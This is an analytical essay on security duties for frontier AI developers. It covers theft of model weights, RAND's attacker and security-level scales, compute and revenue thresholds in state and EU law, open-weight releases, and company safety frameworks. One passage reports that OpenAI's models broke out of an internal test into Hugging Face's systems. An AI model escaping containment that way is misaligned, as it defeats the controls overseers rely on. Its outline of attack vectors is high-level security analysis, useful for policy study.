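# Security Obligations for Frontier AI Developers and the Positions of Companies, Civil Society and Professional Bodies

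## What frontier developers have to protect, and from whom

Security obligations for frontier AI developers are rules, some binding and some voluntary, that require the companies building the most capable AI models to guard those models against theft, tampering and escape, and to report any failures. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though each law sets its own threshold. Several US states have passed laws of this kind, the European Union has a voluntary code, and US federal proposals appeared in 2026. Judging these rules requires some idea of what a thief would want from such a company and who the thief might be.

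### Model weights

A trained AI model is, for most practical purposes, one very large file of numbers called model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's output fits the training data. Anyone who copies the finished file can run the model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, estimates in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes, roughly what a portable hard drive holds.

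A model's weights file holds the result of all the expensive work that goes into developing it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by a US research organisation whose terms most of the debate uses, starts from this point. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding talent and much of the infrastructure. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A thief would also need chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, though the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

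The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that sells access over the internet can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, but it can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. Refusals trained into the model don't help much either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards in minutes. The finding concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but a thief who has the weights is in the same position as a downloader.

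A thief does not get quite the whole value of a stolen model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a scenario in which training stays at about GPT-4's scale while the computing used to answer questions grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold each year anyway as algorithms and chips improve, and would still face the much larger cost of running the model. This is a fair point about a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, but it matters far less for one who wants a few hundred good answers about breaking into a power grid.

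A similar answer applies to the objection that stolen models soon become outdated. In a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, granted that a newer model makes the stolen one less valuable in economic competition between countries, though the thief may still gain years. But for someone who means to do "something terrible" with the model, he said, it makes no difference that the company has a better one a few months later.

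Once someone has copied a model's weights, nobody can take the copy back. The owner may not notice the loss because the original stays where it was, and legal action against one holder doesn't affect copies already passed on. RAND pointed to at least one leading model that had already leaked beyond recall, Meta's Llama in 2023, and perhaps a second, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Nevo plays down the Llama case because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND's experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

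### Research knowledge, unreleased models and the machines

Weights are the most obvious asset to protect, but developers also hold algorithmic insights, the research knowledge about how to train and run a model well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND study to cover them. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen method can therefore save a rival a great deal of hardware.

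Someone who steals model weights has a working model at once, while someone who steals a training method needs chips, data and engineers to use it. For a thief who has those, the method improves every model that follows. Training methods are also much harder to protect. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but methods exist in code, in documents and in people's heads, and some of the most valuable ones can be explained in a short conversation. Brundage doubts that companies can protect most of their algorithmic secrets without giving up too much, and would therefore concentrate on the weights.

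Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are a more serious target for a foreign state than released ones. There is reason to agree because the newest internal model is likely to be the most capable, and the outside world has had no time to prepare for what it can do.

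Developers also have to protect the systems on which models train and run: data centres, chips, networks, and the software that connects them. An attacker may want to damage these systems rather than copy anything. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on the highest level of protection, warned in a talk (Thiergart (2025), *Security*) that an adversary could tamper with training data or the model itself, perhaps so subtly that the developer notices only disappointing results. Thiergart expects such sabotage to become more tempting once AI does much of the research on its own successors, because a delay of a few weeks might then decide a race. Nevo called the software underneath machine learning "shockingly insecure" and blamed the rush to market.

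### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND wrote its 2024 study because developers and policymakers had no common way to talk about how secure a company was. The team interviewed 32 people, among them security staff at frontier companies, government specialists and experts on insider threats (harm by someone with legitimate access, such as an employee). From the interviews and a review of past attacks it drew up 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

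- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access-control system
- going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights
- methods peculiar to AI, including distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one
- reaching supposedly closed data or networks, for instance by wiretap
- physical entry, up to and including military takeover
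- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting a spy hired

The experts then estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single attempt against an average technology company. They gave even amateurs a 40 to 60 percent chance of tricking staff in a way that got them closer to the weights. They put the chance of getting a spy hired at no more than 20 percent for a criminal syndicate and above 80 percent for a top state operation. These figures are rounded judgments, not measurements, and the experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about the stronger ones.

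RAND sorts attackers by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed against each.

| Attacker category | Roughly comparable to | Budget, up to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
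| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with little money but real access | $1 million | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year | $10 million | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

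RAND defines the categories by attackers' resources, so real examples fit them only approximately. SL1 should stop a hobbyist who tries a ready-made toolkit such as Metasploit on any server they can reach. SL2 should stop people like the makers of the SamSam ransomware, who between 2015 and 2018 broke into systems whose owners had not fixed flaws known for years. SL3 should stop someone like the Google engineer who, according to Thiergart, took more than 500 documents on chip design. War on the Rocks (2025) mentions a US indictment over an alleged plot to steal Google's AI technology.

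The SolarWinds operation is a reasonable example of the kind of attack SL4 has to withstand. A group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service planted a backdoor in a network-management product, 18,000 organisations installed it as a routine update, and the attackers then chose more than 200 of them to exploit. By Nevo's account, the attackers had about 14 months inside before anyone caught them. A comparable example for SL5 is Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

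RAND's definition of SL5 is more tentative than its definitions of the four lower levels. A system at one of those levels "can likely" stop the attackers that level covers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to". RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and this weaker claim was about as much as it thought anyone could promise. RAND also said that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They describe what it would take to stop a given attacker but don't specify which attackers a company ought to stop.

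The lower rows of the scale are also outdated. They measure attackers by people, weeks and dollars, which assumes that skill is expensive. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that by April 2026 AI had made offensive hacking far more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Someone with $1,000 and a good AI agent may no longer be an amateur in RAND's sense.

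### Who pays for a theft

Why should any of this be a matter for the law? Companies protect trade secrets all the time without a statute telling them to.

The usual argument for security obligations is that much of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the company. Brundage argues in *Why Security Comes First* that the company pays for security, while a much larger group, perhaps the whole world, bears the harm if there is too little of it. A careless company may never learn of a theft, and even if it does, the public may not. If only one company tightens security, its research slows while its competitors carry on.

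A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security. Let *s* be its security spending, *p(s)* the chance of a theft at that level of spending, *L* the company's own loss from a theft, and *H* the harm to everyone else. The company wants to minimise *s + p(s)L*, so it stops spending when one more dollar would reduce its own expected loss by exactly one dollar. That dollar would also reduce the expected harm to others by *H/L* dollars, which is ten dollars if *H* is ten times *L*.

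One reply is that companies already have a strong commercial incentive to protect their weights, because *L*, their loss from a breach, is enormous. The weights are the most valuable thing a company owns, it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more on them, and a public breach could wreck its reputation. This is partly right. RAND itself says there has always been a commercial motive to secure AI models, and a large *L* does increase spending on security.

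But the size of *L* depends on the thief. After any theft, the company still has its own copy of the model and most likely its customers. A rival that uses the stolen model to undercut it does real commercial damage. An intelligence service that quietly uses the model for hacking costs it very little business, and a terrorist group costs it none unless the story gets out. So the company has the strongest commercial motive to guard against industrial spies and the weakest to guard against the thieves who would do outsiders the most harm. Companies' public statements are at least consistent with this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and others have made no public security commitment. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critical review of company plans, says that every company's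 safety policy explicitly allows it to abandon its security plans. A firm's actual security can still be better than it has promised.

The argument from outside harm is also weaker when *H* is small. If a freely downloadable model can do the same things as a closed one, stealing the closed one adds little danger. In 2023, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quoted a Stanford policy brief that found the evidence of added risk from open models "quite limited". That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from 2026, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, and suggests that the newest systems may rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. *H* is hard to dismiss for models like those, but the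 commercial reply may well be enough for an ordinary model a few steps behind the frontier.

Even where *H* is large, not every rule will work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares AI safety spending with information security, where economists distinguish making a company pay after harm occurs from requiring precautions beforehand. Making companies pay afterwards works badly for thefts that nobody detects, which favours requiring precautions. But the paper also notes that weak safety rules backfired in an earlier model of the AI market, though not in its own model, which includes more competition. Theory therefore doesn't settle how a weak rule would perform.

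*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, lists safety and security practices among the areas where outsiders lack information about AI developers. People who trust the commercial motive to produce good security therefore cannot currently check whether it does. This is a reason to support disclosure even if one opposes a required level of protection.

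Three kinds of organisation have taken positions on these duties. AI companies speak for themselves and through associations such as the Frontier Model Forum. They would bear most of the direct cost and know their own systems best. Civil-society groups include digital-rights groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic misuse, and they don't always agree. Professional bodies such as ISC2 and ISACA certify the security specialists and auditors who would have to do much of the work.

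## Which developers and models the duties should cover

Thousands of companies train or adapt AI models, but only a few hold weights that a foreign intelligence service would go to much trouble to steal. Lawmakers need a test to identify those few, and they have tried using the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, and the model's capabilities. California, New York and Illinois combine computing power with revenue, while the EU combines computing power with a judgment of capability.

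### Training compute

California's SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total, called training compute, includes the original training run and later rounds such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, so its duties begin before the model is finished.

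New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same figure and nearly the same wording. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical". The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which triggers the Act's security duties.

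Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per token of training text for each of the model's parameters, or weights. Roughly two are the multiplication and addition that each weight takes part in when the model makes a prediction, and about four more are needed to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

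That is 20 percent above the states' threshold and twelve times the EU's, so the model falls under all four laws if it reaches those markets. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which in practice excludes very few developers. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm, Crowell & Moring, interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use.

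Small changes to the example can affect which laws apply. With 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the same model would need 9 × 10^25 operations and fall outside all three state laws, though not the EU's law. If the developer then used another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the state laws would apply. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and the formula counts only that part. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion parameters per token would need about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, which is below even the EU's threshold.

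A compute test is useful because a company can apply it before training begins. This matters for security because the weights become worth stealing before training ends. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute test does well on advance notice and simplicity but less well on verification, because any close case has to be decided from the developer's own records.

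The weakness of a fixed computing threshold is that it becomes outdated. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be ordinary products by then. Better methods also let developers achieve the same result with less computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the amount needed halved every eight months. If that continued, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. The threshold would then cover a growing number of unremarkable models and miss some efficient ones that are as capable as today's best.

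Distillation from a stronger model produces such efficient models. The first version of New York's RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It has no separate rule for distilled models, which must themselves pass 10^26 operations to count as frontier models.

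### Revenue

The state laws then divide frontier developers by size. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe their cybersecurity for model weights. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but these laws do not require them to explain how they guard their weights.

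The table applies this to two developers of the same 1.2 × 10^26 model.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Developer with $50 million in revenue | Developer with $2 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | Basic duties only | Framework, including weight security |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | Basic duties only | Framework, including weight security |
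| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | Basic duties only | Framework, including weight security, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | Systemic-risk duties, including security | Systemic-risk duties, including security |

Revenue is a poor measure of what a thief would gain, though it is a reasonable measure of who can afford the paperwork. The state laws treat a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet as small, even though its weights may be as valuable as any. The test also lags, because a company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion in 2027 becomes large only in 2028.

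The New York State Legislature's first text defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing. That test would have covered a rich laboratory without customers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the legislature replaced it with California's revenue threshold. The change made compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it was worse for security.

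The findings in California's SB 53 list "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim but acknowledge that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may be needed. However, the $500 million threshold also excludes small companies at the frontier. A lighter reporting burden for them is easy to defend, but it's much harder to see why their weights should need less protection.

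### Judged capability

The most direct test would measure what a model can do, since that determines its usefulness to a thief, regardless of how many operations were used to train it.

The European Commission can already place a model below the compute threshold in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong there. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company asked in September for mandatory national rules based on capability in the United States. OpenAI's earlier blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would require periodic outside assessments of developers above "specified capability thresholds", but it doesn't give the thresholds.

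The state laws require a large developer's framework to define the capability levels at which the developer considers a model dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have government set these levels instead. Standards officials, national laboratories and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The proposal allows six months to write it, which looks optimistic given how much experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities.

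Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and even then tests can miss some of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, made this point in comments to the US government. It quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the prediction of a model's abilities before training a "fun guessing game", and noted that new ways of prompting or fine-tuning a finished model can bring out abilities that its developer didn't find. A company that waits for a test result before securing a model's weights may therefore act too late. This makes compute the better trigger for starting to protect a model, even if the strength of the protection should depend more on capability.

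### What "unreleased" weights leave out

All three state laws require large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer. OpenAI's June blueprint also uses the word "unreleased". The limit makes sense because developers don't need to guard weights that anyone may download.

Developers sell access to most commercial models through a website or a programming interface but keep the weights on their own or a partner's servers, so it is unclear whether these models count as released.

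A model that customers can use but never receive as a file is, in one sense, clearly unreleased. But the state laws define "deploy" and not "release", and their definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for use. They also require a report with the model's "release date" when the developer deploys it. A developer could therefore argue that a model on sale has been released and that its weights are no longer "unreleased". The duty would then stop covering the weights on the day the model went on sale, although a thief would gain just as much from them the day after. That reading conflicts with the purpose of the laws, and a court might well reject it. The drafters could have removed the doubt by writing "weights that are not publicly available for download".

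Loose wording causes a similar problem in summaries of the European rules. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide to the EU's voluntary code, says protection must last until the model "is either publicly released or decommissioned". This works if public release means publishing the weights, but if it means a product launch, protection could end while the weights are still unpublished.

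The legal definition of a critical safety incident is broader in this respect. It covers theft of a frontier model's weights whether or not the model is on sale, if the theft leads to death or injury. OpenAI's list of incidents that companies should report likewise refers to "sensitive" weights and to deployed models. It would be odd to require companies to report the theft of a commercial model's weights without also requiring them to take precautions against it.

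The phrase "model weights" also doesn't cover algorithmic insights or published files. Secrecy no longer matters for published files, but tampering does, because an attacker who replaced the official download with an altered copy could compromise everyone who installed it.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so a duty to prevent their theft no longer serves a purpose. A rule requiring strong security for every frontier model forever would amount to a ban on publishing weights, and none of the four laws imposes such a rule.

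The security duties apply to open-weight models until their weights are published. The state laws' definitions do not distinguish between open and closed models, and they count making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment. A large developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must therefore secure them until then and also publish a summary of its risk assessments. According to the overview, the EU's code exempts free and open-source models from its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

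A duty to keep model weights secure until the developer has made a considered decision to publish them makes sense even for a company that is committed to openness and plans to release them next month. The developer may change its mind after testing, and a theft would remove its ability to withhold the weights.

Critics of current practice want a standard for deciding whether to publish a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should publish advanced models, and proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects to leaving the assessment to each company's internal rules. It reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of a rival's carefully tested one, without presenting comparable evaluations. *Guardrails for growth*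 (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British policy.

Reviews should cover open-weight models. A common objection is that this achieves nothing because users can strip out the safeguards, but that is a reason to test the models without them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that they should be reviewed. It reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. If a model stripped of its safeguards gives criminals little help, the developer can publish it with some confidence, but if it gives them a lot, publishing it is dangerous because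 users can remove the safeguards.

Defenders of open models think that this puts safeguards in the wrong place. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that society can stop harm at many other points: banks can block fraud, platforms can moderate content, security firms can fix vulnerabilities, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can screen their customers. It also criticises repeated bills in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release, and could make it a crime to upload or even download others. Even Transformer's critical piece grants that open models give startups, teachers and governments tools they couldn't otherwise access, and let independent researchers examine a model directly.

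These outside defences can replace caution before release more fully for some harms than for others. Screening orders for dangerous materials gives defenders time to act, and it works whichever model the buyer consulted. Defenders have much less time to fix software flaws, because attackers can now exploit a new one within hours. The case for reviewing an open release is therefore strongest for models with serious hacking ability and weaker for those that add little to what is already available for download.

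In 2024 the NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that officials monitor the risks of open models, compare the evidence with set thresholds, and restrict releases only if the evidence justified it. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do this monitoring. The approach leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, which is awkward because an open release can't be reversed and the evidence for restricting it may come from an accident.

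However the duties are drafted, they will also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. The Commons committee notes that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. A US state can claim authority over a Chinese model that its residents use, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there.

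### Do the thresholds protect the largest firms?

OpenAI supports most of these duties, which makes some observers suspicious. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) that compliance-heavy rules favour the largest developers because those developers help write the thresholds and audit templates that everyone else has to use. He said this kind of governance can protect them from competitors while looking like a sign of maturity.

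OpenAI states the opposite aim in its June blueprint, which promises to focus on the gravest risks without "unnecessary barriers for startups" and without "locking today's industry structure into law". The state laws it wants Congress to build on exempt small firms from the heavier duties. The objection therefore looks weak as far as the thresholds go, because a startup with $50 million in revenue has far less to do under these laws than OpenAI.

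The argument is stronger for a company that is growing into the top group. If compliance costs $10 million a year whatever a firm's size, it takes 2 percent of revenue from a company that has just passed $500 million and 0.05 percent from one with $20 billion. The newcomer would also face tests and audit methods that older firms had helped to design. OpenAI's blueprint asks the federal testing body, CAISI, to work with frontier developers, academics and security agencies on methods for measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development.

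Government purchasing could matter even more. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to run frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. It also proposes letting developers release a model if CAISI misses its evaluation deadline. Under both proposals, a developer still waiting for CAISI after the deadline could sell to the public but not to the government, which would most affect small firms without other large customers.

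Lawmakers could keep the duties and ease the burden on small firms by having public bodies write the audit templates and by phasing in costs above the revenue threshold. Exempting small firms from security duties altogether would be worse, because a thief who can't get into the largest company will try a less guarded one with a similar model.

### Inference providers, deployers and users

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, asks governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: frontier developers; inference providers, which host and run models; deployers, which offer models or applications to end users; and the end users themselves. The paper appeared after OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI presents the matter as urgent because it expects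 advanced hacking abilities to become widely available soon.

This would be a large change from the state laws. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the RAISE Act doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

The case for including inference providers is strong. A cloud company that runs a closed model may hold a copy of its weights, which a thief could steal instead of the developer's copy. With an open-weight model, the host may be the only party able to notice that a customer is using it to attack someone, since the developer can't see how the model is used after it is downloaded. Deployers control which passwords, databases and tools an AI agent can reach, so a developer can't fix a hospital's decision to give its chatbot access to every patient record.

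The proposal is harder to apply to parties further from the developer. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer is provider, deployer and user at once, and no regulator is going to inspect that computer. Duties on deployers are also in tension with OpenAI's promise in June to avoid needless barriers for developers who build on frontier models, because a five-person startup that sells an application built on someone else's model is a deployer. And the more parties share a duty, the easier it becomes for each to blame another after a failure. In the Hugging Face case, both the models that escaped and the controls that failed to contain them were OpenAI's. A law that extends duties to other parties would need to state that the developer's own duties remain in full.

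## How high the required level of security should be

Once a legislature has decided which developers to cover, it has to tell them how well to guard their models. It can word that duty in several ways, and the wording affects how much protection the public gets almost as much as the level of security the drafters intended.

### Four ways to word the duty

If a contractor copied the weights of an unreleased model to a personal laptop and sold them to a criminal gang, what would a regulator have to prove to punish the company?

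If the law requires "adequate" or "reasonable" security, the regulator has to persuade a court that the company's protection fell short, and the company will bring experts to testify that its competitors do much the same. Such wording stays useful as attackers improve, because the standard for adequate security rises too. But a company can't be sure in advance that it complies, and a regulator will struggle to act before something has gone wrong.

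A law can instead name the attacker and require, for example, protection against crime syndicates and dishonest employees. This ties the duty to its purpose. It also becomes more demanding over time, because if AI lets a gang do what only an intelligence service could do before, the company has to defend against that too. But violations are hard to prove. A single theft doesn't show that a company broke the law, since even a company at RAND's SL3 "can likely" stop such attackers, which is not a guarantee. Suppose a company's defences stop 80 percent of attempts. The chance that they stop five independent attempts in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of stopping all five, the company would have to stop about 96 percent of single attempts. A duty to "withstand crime syndicates" could mean an 80 percent chance of stopping each attempt or an 80 percent chance of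 stopping all five, and if the law doesn't specify which, the courts will have to decide.

A list of controls is much easier to enforce. If the list includes blocking copies to unmanaged devices, an inspector can check before any theft whether the contractor's laptop should have triggered a block. But a company can comply with every item and still lose its weights through a gap the list doesn't cover. Lists also become outdated, and writing them takes expertise. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, suggests drawing on the expertise of the national security community, which has experience with state attackers that many companies lack.

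The lightest form requires a company only to publish its own security plan and follow it. The regulator compares the plan with what the company did. It can easily show a breach if the plan promised to block copying to private laptops, but it has almost no case if the plan promised to "manage access carefully". Companies therefore have a reason to write vague plans, although publication does give outsiders something to read and compare.

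### Where the existing laws stand

The laws now in force or about to take effect use all four forms, sometimes in combination.

| Text | What it requires | Who chooses the level |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | An "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | Regulators and courts |
| EU Code of Practice | A stated goal that names attackers, plus listed controls or equivalents | The company, within limits |
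| California SB 53 | A published framework on how the company "approaches" securing unreleased weights | The company |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, but "in detail" and on how the company "handles" it | The company, unless the regulator adds rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's wording, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The company |

The EU's Code of Practice adds some detail to Article 55. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must write a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers their defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. Signatories must then adopt the controls listed in an appendix, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. For example, the appendix requires companies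 to account for every stored copy of the weights, and suggests keeping a secure internal register of where the copies are.

RAND's SL3 is meant to stop the first two groups of attackers, but the final Code doesn't require it. The Code mentions the RAND study only as an example of guidance that a company can compare itself with when it reports to the EU's AI Office. An earlier draft seems to have gone further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample *Safety and Security Framework* that calls for security "meeting at least RAND SL3" and apparently followed the Code's third draft. The version updated in August, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), is based mainly on the final text.

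Dropping the number loosened the duty, though perhaps less than it appears. A company whose model would interest a foreign intelligence service can hardly claim that it doesn't expect an attack from one, so an honest Security Goal for the most capable models should name states as expected attackers. Signatories must also explain to the AI Office how their measures meet the goal. But the Code doesn't specify how reliably the measures must stop the named attackers, and signatories may phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

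The Code is clearer than the state laws about when protection can end. Protection must last until the weights are available for public download or securely deleted, so putting a model on sale doesn't end it. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can already download. This exception is sensible because a thief would gain little, but each strong open-weight release also exempts some closed models.

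California, New York and Illinois take the lightest approach. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with its framework, so a company's own promises become legally binding. But it sets no minimum for those promises. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company may redact whatever its cybersecurity requires, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction where it can. It may also weaken its own security requirements if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

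The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is a little stricter. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the security of its weights, so it will be harder to comply with a paragraph of generalities. More may depend on the state's Department of Financial Services. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the act gives broad rulemaking power to this department, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The department could at least define "in detail". It is less certain that it could set a minimum level of security, because the provision it would be interpreting only requires companies to describe their security.

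The Illinois General Assembly added an audit of whether a company has substantially complied with the law and with its own framework. The audit makes it riskier for a company to make false promises, but modest promises are as acceptable as before.

### What the companies promise

Because the state laws bind companies to their own frameworks, the level of security they require depends heavily on what those frameworks contain.

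Anthropic used to tie security to capability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protection each one needed, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't provide that protection in time. In February, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments, such as meeting one of RAND's security levels, make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind a less careful rival. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

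One company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on, which is a better argument for a law than for a weaker promise. A company that would accept strict security if it were required of everyone else should have little objection to a statute that binds everyone, at least within one country.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has raised the level it promises. According to Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, its 2025 framework promised only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The April 2026 version raises this to what the company calls "Security Level 2+", which the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND's definition of SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, so the "2+" label is a little odd. Presumably the company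 doesn't want to promise to stop them as reliably as SL3 implies. The same analysis welcomes the change but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

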